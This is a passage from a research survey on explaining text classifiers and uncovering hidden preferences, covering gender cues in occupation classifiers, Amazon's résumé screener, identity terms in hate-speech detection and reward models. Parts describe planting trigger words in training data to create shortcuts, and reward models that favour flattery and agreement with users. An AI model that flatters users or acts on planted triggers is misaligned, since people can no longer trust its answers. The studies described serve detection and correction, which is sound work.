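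They applied this to a RoBERTa model that assigned online biographies to 27 occupations with 87.5% accuracy. They first removed gender from h by repeatedly deleting every direction from which a linear model could predict it. The largest effect, a δ of 0.804, was on paralegal against attorney. Since the share can't exceed 1, paralegal's average share was then below 0.2, and the model now favoured attorney. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. The next largest effects were 0.225 for professor against teacher and 0.108 for accountant against psychologist. The model used gender most to separate occupations with similar work but different proportions of men and women.

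They also masked only the names and pronouns in the text. δ was again high for paralegal against attorney, but only 0.105. It was 0.035 for nurse against physician and 0.0002 for paralegal against composer. One likely reason for the gap between 0.804 and 0.105 is that the first procedure removed too much. When nine in ten paralegals are women, a direction that predicts gender probably also carries information about paralegal work. Masking names and pronouns may also miss other signs of gender in the biographies. The smaller figure is therefore easier to interpret, but it may be too low.

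As a check, Jacovi and colleagues planted opening words such as "Indeed," and "Though," in sentence pairs so that the opening gave away one label. The explanation should then highlight the planted word only in comparisons that involve that label, and it did in 96% to 98% of cases.

### Changing the text until the label changes

Deleting "oil" from "harbour scenes in oil" leaves an odd sentence, and the classifier may be reacting to the oddness. A counterfactual edit replaces the word with another so that the sentence still reads naturally. If changing "oil" to "watercolour" makes the classifier reject a painter it had shortlisted, the change of medium caused the rejection.

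Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, automated the search for such edits. They first trained a second model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text to suit a given label, placing the gaps where the classifier's gradients were largest. Then they blanked out part of a new text, gave the editor the label they wanted, and had it write 15 versions. They repeated this with larger and smaller gaps, keeping the versions that brought the classifier closest to the new label, until one changed the classifier's decision.

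On film reviews, the edits changed the classifier's decision every time and altered 17% to 19% of the words. On newsgroup messages, they changed the decision 99% of the time and altered 26% to 27% of the words. Without the editor's special training, the film-review edits were about twice as large. The search is slow, taking about 15 seconds per review.

One favourable review ended with a score of 7/10. Changing this to 4/10 made the classifier label the review unfavourable, although the text was still full of praise. Ross and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied on such scores in general. They compared how often each word was removed or inserted in 902 very small edits with how often it occurred in the reviews. The editor removed "4/10" far more often than its frequency would predict when making reviews favourable, and removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" when making them unfavourable.

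An edit shows one change that is enough to reverse a decision, but there may be others. If the smallest edit to a biography doesn't change the word "oil", the network may still prefer oil. Ross and colleagues compared their editor's edits to 76 reviews with edits that people had written. Both kinds were small, but the editor changed only about 30% of the words that people changed.

When the developer already suspects a feature, a search is unnecessary. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, simply swap names. They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures, one at a time. A model for toxicity or sentiment should usually give the same score whoever the comment is about. Their main measure for a name n is the average change it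 causes:

sensitivity to n = average of f(comment with n) − f(original comment)

They also recorded the gap between each comment's highest and lowest scores. The average gap was 0.10 to 0.12 for the toxicity model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, and 0.36 to 0.42 for the sentiment model, whose scores run from −1 to 1. Some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. These shifts were large enough to matter for moderation, because roughly 10% to 40% of the comments that the model labelled toxic, depending on the threshold, could change label when the name changed.

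For the painters, the developer would swap "oil" for "watercolour" in all 600 oil biographies. In the medium-only model, each swap lowers the probability by 0.50. If the average drop in the network is only 0.10, most of the 50-point gap between its predictions for the two media comes from something else in the biographies. The test assumes that the swap shouldn't matter, which is not always true. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that being "like Hitler" and being "like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores.

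### Which training texts led to the decision?

Word scores and edits can show that a network favours oil, but not where the preference came from. Influence functions estimate how a decision would change without a particular training text. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) tested them on BERT in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*.

The obvious way to find a text's influence is to retrain the model without it, but nobody can afford to do this for every training text. Influence functions replace retraining with an estimate:

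influence of training text i = ∇L(decision) · H⁻¹ ∇L(text i)

Each ∇L is the gradient of the loss for a text, which gives the direction that text pushes the model's weights. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. A positive result means the training text supported the decision, so removing that text should make the model less confident in the decision.

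In the medium-only painter model, the effect of removing one biography can be computed exactly. An oil painter's probability of being shortlisted is 420/600, or 0.7000. Removing a shortlisted oil painter lowers it to 419/599, or 0.6995, and removing a rejected one raises it to 420/599, or 0.7012. Removing a watercolourist doesn't change it. The influential biographies therefore include painters of every style and subject who have only oil in common, which is the clue to the preference.

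The formula is exact only for models simpler than BERT, so Han and colleagues checked it. For each test text, they retrained the model without the 10% of training texts that had the highest influence scores. Confidence in the original decision fell by 6.0% on film reviews and by 11.6% on sentence pairs. When they removed a random 10% instead, confidence fell by 1.7% on film reviews and rose by 0.1% on sentence pairs.

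They then examined a pair that the model had classified correctly. The first sentence was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary", and the second, "The secretary encouraged the manager", follows from it. The most influential training pairs were about different things, but the sentences in each pair shared many words. This suggests that the model relied on shared words and had not learned how active and passive sentences relate. Gradient scores would not have shown this, because word overlap is a relation between two sentences and not a feature of any single word. On film reviews, where single words matter more, gradients and influence largely agreed.

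To measure how much the model relied on shared words, Han and colleagues plotted each training pair's word overlap against its influence and fitted a curve. A strong U shape means that the pairs that most support the decision and those that most oppose it mostly have high overlap. The U shape was about five times as pronounced on test pairs built to have complete overlap as on ordinary ones. It was equally pronounced whether or not the model concluded that the second sentence followed from the first, so the model apparently responded to the overlap whichever answer it gave.

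Han and colleagues caution that finding a feature in the influential texts is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. For example, the shortlisted oil painters might also have longer biographies. The method is also slow, taking about ten minutes to score 10,000 training texts for one decision on a graphics card of the time.

### From one decision to the whole model

A high score for "oil" in one biography is evidence only about how the network classified that biography. To claim that the network prefers oil in general, the developer needs a way to combine many explanations without reading them all.

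Ribeiro and colleagues' approach, which chose the messages in their crowd-worker studies, is to pick a few texts whose explanations cover the important words. They put LIME's scores into a table W with a row for each text and a column for each word. The importance of word j is

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

so a word that matters in many texts ranks high. The algorithm then picks texts one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most importance not yet covered. A second biography in which only "oil" matters would add nothing.

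Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, cluster all the explanations instead. They compute gradient scores for the words in each text, keep the five highest-scoring words, and represent them as a vector with an entry for every word in the vocabulary. A standard clustering algorithm then groups texts whose classifications depended on similar words. Biographies on different subjects would fall in the same cluster if "oil" and "canvas" dominated their explanations.

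They first tested this on film-review data in which they had planted pairs of nonsense words that determined the label. One cluster contained all 227 planted examples and nothing else. They then grouped 2,500 ordinary reviews that BERT had classified as unfavourable into five clusters. The top terms in four clusters included words such as "terrible" and "boring". In the fifth, they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", the same numerical scores that Ross and colleagues had found through edits. About 98% of the reviews in this cluster contained a numerical score, but the cluster included only half of the 245 reviews with one. Clusters based on how strongly words were associated with the predicted label did not isolate these reviews.

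On Wikipedia comments, the method exposed a group of automatically generated messages beginning "redirect talk", which the model apparently treated as a strong sign of harmlessness. These messages made up more than 1% of the test set. Ebert and colleagues also took the ten words with the highest average scores in toxic comments and inserted them into harmless ones. Inserting a single word raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.31 for words chosen by their association with the toxic label. This confirms that the model was sensitive to the words but doesn't show that this sensitivity was a mistake, since an insult should raise the score. The method's vectors also ignore word order and text length, so a preference involving either would not form a cluster.

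### Features inside the network

Scoring individual words can obscure a preference for a concept that many words express. If the network responds to "oil", "linseed" and "impasto" alike, each word may get only a modest score, so that none stands out. Newer methods look for the shared concept inside the network.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a planted preference through GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They put one actor's name into some favourable film reviews and another's into some unfavourable ones, altering 0.3% of the training data. Inserting the "unfavourable" actor into favourable test reviews then reduced accuracy from 84% to 54%. To find which components were responsible, they ran the model on a review with the planted name, replaced one component's output with what it produced for a neutral name, and checked whether the decision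 shifted. Most of the effect came from a few attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. These heads pushed the model towards a label when it reached the name, before it had processed the rest of the review. Eshuijs and colleagues used this finding to build an attribution method that traces the heads' contributions back to particular words.

Sparse autoencoders work without a planted cue. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies one to a BERT model that sorts news articles by topic. The model internally represents each word or part of a word as a list of 768 numbers. The autoencoder learns to rebuild this list using only eight of its 6,144 features at a time. This restriction encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable thing. One feature responded to sports statistics.

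Nobody can inspect thousands of features, so their tool ranks them by how they relate to the classifier's decisions. For example, it can calculate, for each feature, how often the model wrongly labels articles containing it as business. The developer in the painter example would ask which features go with a prediction of "shortlisted", and a feature for oil painting might rank near the top even if the biographies used many different words for it. Five doctoral students who tried the tool generally liked it, but some features had no clear meaning, and the short extracts it showed made it hard to tell whether the model or the label was wrong.

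These rankings show only correlation with the model's decisions. Switching a feature off is one way to test whether the decisions depend on it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) lists features with a strong effect on an occupation classifier. Some respond to terms from medicine or academia, and others detect "he" or female names. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes a related procedure called SHIFT, in which a person removes the features they judge irrelevant to the task. This is meant to repair the classifier, but if its decisions change, that is also evidence that it had been using those features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a faster version that needs fewer features, although people still identify the gender-related ones by hand.

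Language models can do some of the naming. *Position* (2025) describes a method that selects the sparse features that best predict a label and has a language model describe each one. For the painters, one result might be "biographies that discuss oil technique are more likely to be shortlisted". The method produced better hypotheses than just prompting a language model or counting phrases. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends it to account for factors the researcher already knows about. The developer could then control for the medium and look for what else predicts shortlisting.

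Both methods explain a set of labels, so to study a classifier, the developer would have to replace the jury's decisions with the classifier's predictions. The descriptions also need checking. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an AI agent proposes a meaning for a feature, runs test cases and revises its proposal. This checks only what the feature responds to. Finding out whether the classifier depends on the feature requires a causal test, such as the one Ravuru and Srivastava run after finding correlations in the data.

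## Which unexpected preferences have been found?

The preference for oil is an invented example, and no published study appears to describe a real classifier that favoured artists for their medium. In the closest documented cases, classifiers responded to signs of gender in biographies and résumés. Researchers have also found unexpected preferences in classifiers for hate speech and news, and in the reward models used to train chatbots.

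### Gender in online biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied the task of predicting a person's occupation from an online biography, which recruiters might want to automate. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They collected 397,340 biographies across 28 occupations, ranging from 1,406 for rappers to 118,400 for professors. The classifiers had to use the rest of each biography to predict the occupation named in its first sentence.

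The researchers compared a logistic regression on the words in the text, a logistic regression on the average of the words' embeddings, and a neural network that read the words in order. For each occupation, they took the share of women whom the classifier labelled correctly and subtracted the share of men. The word-based classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set, so their share of the surgeons it recognised was

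(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

A recruiter who used the classifier to find surgeons would therefore get a list with an even smaller proportion of women than the biographies had. Other occupations showed the same pattern. The gender gap correlated with the proportion of women in the occupation at 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the classifier. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated repeated use, with the people recognised in one round becoming the candidates for the next. The minority gender's share kept shrinking.

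These gaps could arise even if the classifiers didn't use gender, because male and female surgeons may describe different kinds of work. To isolate the effect of the obvious signs of gender, the researchers removed first names and swapped pronouns and titles ("she" became "he", and "Mr" became "Ms"). The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-based classifier, 12.2% with the embeddings and 4.6% with the network. For example, the word-based classifier labelled some male paralegals as attorneys until the swap. Jacovi and colleagues later found their largest gender effect between these two occupations.

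When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns before training, overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gender gaps shrank, but some remained very large. The correlation between the gap and the proportion of women fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

Biographies without names or pronouns still contained clues to gender. The researchers trained new classifiers to predict gender from these biographies, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. The word-based classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

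To find which words indicated gender, they looked at the network's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to its internal summary of the text. The gender classifier gave the most attention to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation classifier gave more attention to "women" when it had no names or pronouns to use, which suggests that it was using the word as a substitute for them. Attention is weaker evidence than the swaps, however, because it doesn't show whether a prediction would change without the word. The occupation classifier also gave some attention to "women" in occupations with little or no gender gap.

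The likely cause is that most occupations have an uneven mix of men and women in online biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the people in these biographies differ from the overall workforce, so the skew comes partly from a real imbalance in the occupations and partly from where the texts were collected.

Newer studies have reused the biographies to test remedies. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) pairs an occupation made up mostly of men with one made up mostly of women. The words people use about their jobs predicted the occupation so well that the experimenters had to mislabel 25% of the training biographies to make gender a competitive predictor. Gender therefore seems to be a secondary cue in this data, which fits the small share of predictions that changed when De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped pronouns. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal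 in Language Models* (2026) uses the task of telling attorneys from paralegals. For some settings, there were too few original biographies to build a reasonably large training set with the chosen mix of genders, so the experimenters made more by editing the gender in existing ones.

### Amazon's résumé screener

The best-known case from industry is a recruiting tool at Amazon. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. The company's team began work in 2014 on programs that would rate job applicants from one to five stars. It built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women.

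The models gave lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants had, such as writing common kinds of code. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* points out that "women's" may have reflected membership of women's organisations. If so, the case resembles the painters' association in the invented example, except that membership counted against the applicant.

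Dastin traced the preference to the training data, ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. But if the labels recorded past hiring decisions, a mostly male pool would not be enough to produce the preference. If Amazon had hired the same proportion of male and female applicants, "women's" would have had a weight near zero, just as oil would if the jury had shortlisted half of the painters in each medium. Either past decisions had favoured men, or the models learned to score résumés higher when they resembled the typical one. Dastin's sources did not describe the labels, so both explanations remain possible.

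Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but this could not guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways. In the biographies, for example, gender remained partly predictable without names or pronouns. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The tool had also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Nobody outside the company has been able to check the data or the models, so the case rests on anonymous accounts.

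### Names of communities in hate speech

Hate speech classifiers can treat an identity term as a sign of abuse, like the toxicity classifier that Dixon and colleagues studied. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) used attributions to find and reduce this preference. They trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and separately on 7,896 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Annotators had labelled 2,027 of the Gab posts as hateful.

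Their explanation method, sampling and occlusion (SOC), estimates what a word contributes regardless of its neighbours. A language model fills in many alternatives for the words around it. In each version, SOC then masks the word and records how far the classifier's score for hate falls:

φ(word) = average of [s(text with the word) − s(text with the word masked)]

Here s is the classifier's score before it becomes a probability. "Muslim" has a high φ if it raises the score whatever the surrounding words are, and a lower φ if it raises the score only alongside an insult.

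The 20 words with the highest average φ in the Gab model included many slurs, but also "jews", "islam", "muslim", "mexican" and "homosexuality". To see whether this caused mistakes, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained one of 25 identity terms. They assumed that none of the articles was hateful, but BERT labelled about 22% of them as hate speech. The 25 terms came from the highest-weighted words in a simpler logistic regression trained on the same posts, so the data already linked these words to the hateful label. The posts were a random sample from Gab, so a larger sample from the site would probably contain the same skew.

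Kennedy and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × sum of φ(w)² over the identity terms w in the text

α sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero only when identity terms have no effect by themselves. The classifier can still learn that an identity term combined with other words is hateful, because φ averages over different surrounding words. As a simpler alternative, the researchers deleted the 25 terms from all the texts.

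*Reproducibility Report* (Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick, 2021) repeated the experiments using the original code. The table compares the two sets of results for models trained on Gab. F1 here measures how well a classifier detects hateful posts.

| Training on Gab posts | F1, Kennedy and colleagues | News articles correct, Kennedy and colleagues | F1, Purohit and colleagues | News articles correct, Purohit and colleagues |
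|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 77.8% | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4% | 89.8% | 57.8% | 84.4% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5% | 83.2% | 64.2% | 74.6% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7% | 90.1% | Not reported | Not reported |

In the original experiments, the strong penalty reduced the share of news articles wrongly labelled as hateful from 22% to 10%, and F1 fell by about one point. Deleting the identity terms reduced those errors just as much, but the classifier then found only 60% of the hateful posts instead of 67%, because whether a post is hateful often depends on whom it is about. After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by φ, while "infection" rose 2,556 places and "punished" rose 491.

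Purohit and colleagues got lower scores throughout. The weak penalty still improved both measures by about four points, but results varied by about that much or more between runs. With the Stormfront dataset, the strong penalty had raised accuracy on news articles from 92.3% to 95.4% for Kennedy and colleagues. In the repeat, it lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.9%. On a third dataset, of tweets, the penalty raised F1 from 51.6% to 66.4%. The evidence that these classifiers gave too much weight to identity terms is therefore stronger than the evidence that the penalty reliably corrects it. All these results are for BERT as it was in 2020 and 2021.

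### News outlets, old labels and emotive words

Misinformation detection has a close parallel to the newsgroup classifier that relied on email headers. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers used articles from a collection of 1.12 million published by 260 outlets in 2019. Fact-checkers had rated the outlets, and the creators of the collection gave every article its outlet's rating. A classifier trained on these labels can do better by recognising the outlet, even when the article is not typical of it.

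Bašić and colleagues trained two classifiers to separate reliable from unreliable news, using 10,000 articles. They first split the articles at random, so that the same outlets appeared in training and testing. They then repeated the experiment with different outlets in the test set.

| Classifier | Same outlets in training and testing | New outlets in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.8% | 74.5% |
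| DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) | 91.3% | 75.4% |

DistilBERT's advantage almost disappeared on new outlets, so much of what it had learned was probably specific to the outlets in its training data. The developers could see the cause in the logistic regression's weights, where names of news organizations ranked high. "Tass", a Russian news agency, was the third most important term, "ap" (Associated Press) the seventh and "natural news" the ninth. "Breitbart", "cnn" and "rt" were also in the top 50.

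The researchers then checked whether SHAP would have found these names. They averaged the size of each term's SHAP score over the articles and compared the top 50 terms with the top 50 by weight. SHAP's list contained many ordinary words, such as "on", "and" and "the", but only one outlet name, "tass", in 30th place. They concluded that SHAP might not suit text.

Another possible reason is that the two rankings measure different things. In a linear model with independent features, a word's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by how far its value in the text differs from the average. Suppose a painter model has the earlier weights of 2.23 for oil and 2.38 for association membership. If oil appears in 60% of the biographies, its average SHAP score, ignoring sign, is 2.23 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.07. If membership appears in 10%, its average is only 2.38 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.43, so it ranks second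 despite its larger weight. Outlet names are also much rarer than "the", so they can rank low in an average over all articles even if each individual score is correct. The same formula may explain why SHAP sometimes listed one word as the strongest evidence for opposite labels in different articles, which Bašić and colleagues considered impossible. A word's score changes sign when its value falls below the average, so a word whose presence counts towards one label counts towards the other when it is absent.

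Old labels caused a different problem in a classifier that assigns topics to news stories. In *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025) audited a model trained on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. They had been using it in their own research when they noticed that one of its 600 topics was "blacks", a label the newspaper had given to 22,332 articles. To find out what the model associated with the label, they ran LIME on 20 articles from each of four collections, including national news and Black news outlets from 2023. Each article scored at least 0.2 for the label, their research tool's threshold for displaying it.

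Words such as "racial" and "racism" raised the score, but so did "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women". The researchers suspected that the label worked partly as a general detector of stories about racism, so they tested it on two articles about discrimination against Asian Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. One scored 0.35, mainly because it contained the word "racism", and the other scored only 0.04. Of four articles they tested about the Black Lives Matter movement, three scored between 0.65 and 0.77, with "Black" as the strongest cue. The fourth scored 0.02, apparently because it mostly used the abbreviation "BLM".

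Bhargava and colleagues attribute these results to the age of the training data and the way the newspaper wrote about race at the time. The "discrimination" label accompanied 17% of the articles labelled "blacks", which would explain why words about racism became cues. Labels for Asian Americans existed in the archive but were too rare to be among the 600 topics, so the model had no better label for the pandemic stories. The researchers chose these test articles by hand because they expected mistakes, so the scores show possible failures but can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

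Classifiers that detect slanted language can also react to the wrong words. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, used SHAP to compare two models that label news sentences as biased or unbiased. Emotive and judgemental words dominated the scores in both. "Dubious", for instance, counted strongly towards the biased label, although a reporter may be quoting someone or describing a claim that really is dubious. In the first model, such words dominated whether the prediction was right or wrong. Its SHAP scores were larger on unbiased sentences it wrongly flagged than on biased sentences it correctly flagged, so a large score did not indicate a correct prediction. The second model, which had additional training on news-related text, showed the opposite pattern.

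Ghosh gives the share of false alarms as 15.6% for the first model and 5.7% for the second, which matches their share of the sentences selected for SHAP (37 of 237 and 12 of 212). The models' accuracy, precision and recall imply that the full test set had about 440 unbiased sentences, so the first model wrongly flagged about 8% of them and the second about 3%. The second model flagged fewer sentences of both kinds, catching 70% of the biased ones compared with 80% for the first. Ghosh did not trace the preference for emotive words to counts in the training data. The comparison of the models' attributions is also tentative, because the second model produced only 12 false alarms.

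### Length, lists and flattery in reward models

Most of the classifiers above are small by current standards. Similar preferences matter for large language models because many developers train them with reward models. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has chosen the better one, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 depends on the difference between the two scores, through the same sigmoid as in logistic regression:

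P(answer 1 preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether reward models favor length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrite the result to undo the change. Because the model had rewritten both versions, they differed mainly in the chosen feature. The researchers made 100 such pairs for each feature and asked three people to judge each pair.

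The four reward models tested preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked lists almost as much, and the models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on only about 15% of those pairs. But they disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The average disagreement rate over all five features was 39.4%. Chatbots used as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

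All four reward models had learned from the same collection of human choices, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from it. When only one answer used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

The one-feature model shows how such mild skews could produce much stronger preferences. A reward model that used only list formatting would learn a weight of ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64, and one that used only jargon would learn ln(0.544/0.456) = 0.18. Both weights are small, but whenever two answers differ only in that feature, the one that has it scores higher. Similarly, the medium-only painter model turned a 70% share into a prediction that the jury would shortlist every oil painter. Real reward models use many other features, so their preferences are less absolute.

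To correct the preferences, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to add it to the answer people had rejected. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs and some ordinary ones. This reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

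Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so the correction went too far by adding only pairs in which the answer with the feature loses. If 1,000 original pairs include 655 in which the list wins and 345 in which it loses, adding 310 losses would balance them, and adding more would teach the model to dislike lists. Even balancing them exactly would be a mistake if readers do find lists easier to use.

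Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the five features in advance, whereas *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features in preference data that predict which answer people prefer. Across seven datasets, a small number of understandable features accounted for most of what an unrestricted model could predict. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the people who labelled two other datasets disliked them. On LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples and reported a 37% gain in safety without reducing general performance. All of these preferences were found in the data, and a reward model trained on that data could learn them.

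Flattery has been particularly hard to remove. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces it to people who prefer answers that affirm their own views, since a reward model trained on their choices will score agreement higher. But flattery also appeared when a language model made the choices. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's model Gemma chose between answers using the principles Anthropic publishes for its model Claude, which discourage flattery. The reward model trained on these choices scored answers on a list of named behaviours, and it still gave flattery a positive weight. The researchers then required undesirable behaviours to have weights of zero or below, which made the reward model less sensitive to users' stated opinions. This remedy works only for behaviours that someone has thought to list.

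*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested agreement more directly by adding a suggested answer to the user's question. The test used only questions that the reward model had got right without a suggestion, so ignorance could not explain a change of choice. Reward models still favored answers that agreed with the user. Inside the network, this preference overlapped with the signal for a good answer, so subtracting one direction did not remove it. Style preferences also persist, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for features such as the number of paragraphs when the model scores an answer.

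Removing one preference can strengthen the effect of another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for length:

new reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Tokens are words or parts of words, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

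A test on a fixed set of answers can miss this, because the language model writes different answers once the reward changes. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated only from the fixed answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another feature. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting such preferences reported enough evidence to tell the difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed that their correction changed the reward models' choices on prepared pairs, but they did not show how a language model trained with the corrected reward would write.

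### What the cases share, and how common such preferences are

In most of these cases, the unwanted feature helped the classifier fit its training data, and several different words could indicate it. Deleting pronouns still left "husband", and neutralising "women's" still left "executed", both of which can indicate gender. Removing specific words is therefore a weak remedy when a preference depends on a broader concept.

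Explanations were also rarely conclusive by themselves. The clearest evidence of harm came from swapping pronouns, examining news articles that BERT wrongly flagged, and testing a classifier on outlets it had not seen. The causes are less certain than the preferences. The misinformation labels were deliberately based on the outlets, and Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often people chose lists, but the cause of the Amazon preference is partly guesswork. Even a skew that researchers can measure in the data is only a likely cause until they train another model without the skew and find that the preference disappears.

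We also can't tell from these cases how many classifiers have unexpected preferences. Researchers tested for preferences involving gender, identity terms and flattery because they already suspected them, and often chose data with a large skew. Studies that find nothing attract less attention, which makes such preferences look more common than they are. But companies have little reason to publish faults in their own systems, and the public knows about Amazon's screener only because people spoke to a reporter.

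Some of the studies measure how often a preference changes a decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that changing the pronouns in biographies changed the predicted occupation for 4.6% to 12.2% of them, for three classifiers on one dataset. Estimating how common such preferences are would require testing a sample of classifiers in actual use for a list of features fixed in advance, and reporting every result, including negative ones. Ravuru and Srivastava came closer to this by testing lists of skewed features. They found that BERT depended on nearly all of them for sentence pairs but not measurably on any for film reviews. Because the rates differed so much for the same model on two tasks, a general rate cannot be inferred from a few well-known cases.

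## Can an explanation reveal a bias that nobody suspects?

Developers can use explanations to confirm a preference they already suspect. A developer who wonders about oil paint, for example, can look up the scores for "oil" or replace the word with another medium. Discovering a preference that nobody had in mind is harder, because the developer has to notice it among everything else the explanation shows. Researchers have used LIME to discover that the newsgroup classifier relied on email headers, and edits to discover that a film review classifier relied on numerical scores. But these successes don't show how many preferences the same methods missed. To measure that, researchers plant a cue in the training data, so that they know what a good explanation should show.

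### Planted words

Attribution methods can give the same word opposite rankings. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a BERT model that classifies film reviews. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in its sentence, two gave it the lowest, and a fourth put it in the middle. A developer could not tell from these scores whether the model had a preference about people's names.

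To find out which methods to trust, the researchers took texts from real datasets, inserted made-up words at random positions and set each label based on those words alone. Adding these altered texts made the datasets 20% larger. In the simplest version, a single made-up word determined the label. In another, the word determined the label only if a second made-up word was also present. In a third, the label depended on the order of two made-up words.

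Before testing any explanation, Bastings and colleagues checked that the models used the planted words. On new texts containing a cue, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. They then measured each method's precision, the share of planted words among its top-scoring words. They counted the top word for a one-word cue and the top two for a two-word cue. The table gives the range over three datasets, two of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads words in order.

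| Method | BERT, one-word cue | BERT, two-word cues | LSTM, one-word cue | LSTM, two-word cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

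No method did well everywhere. The plain gradient was nearly perfect on BERT but found only about half of the words in two-word cues on the LSTM. Integrated gradients did much worse than the plain gradient on BERT.

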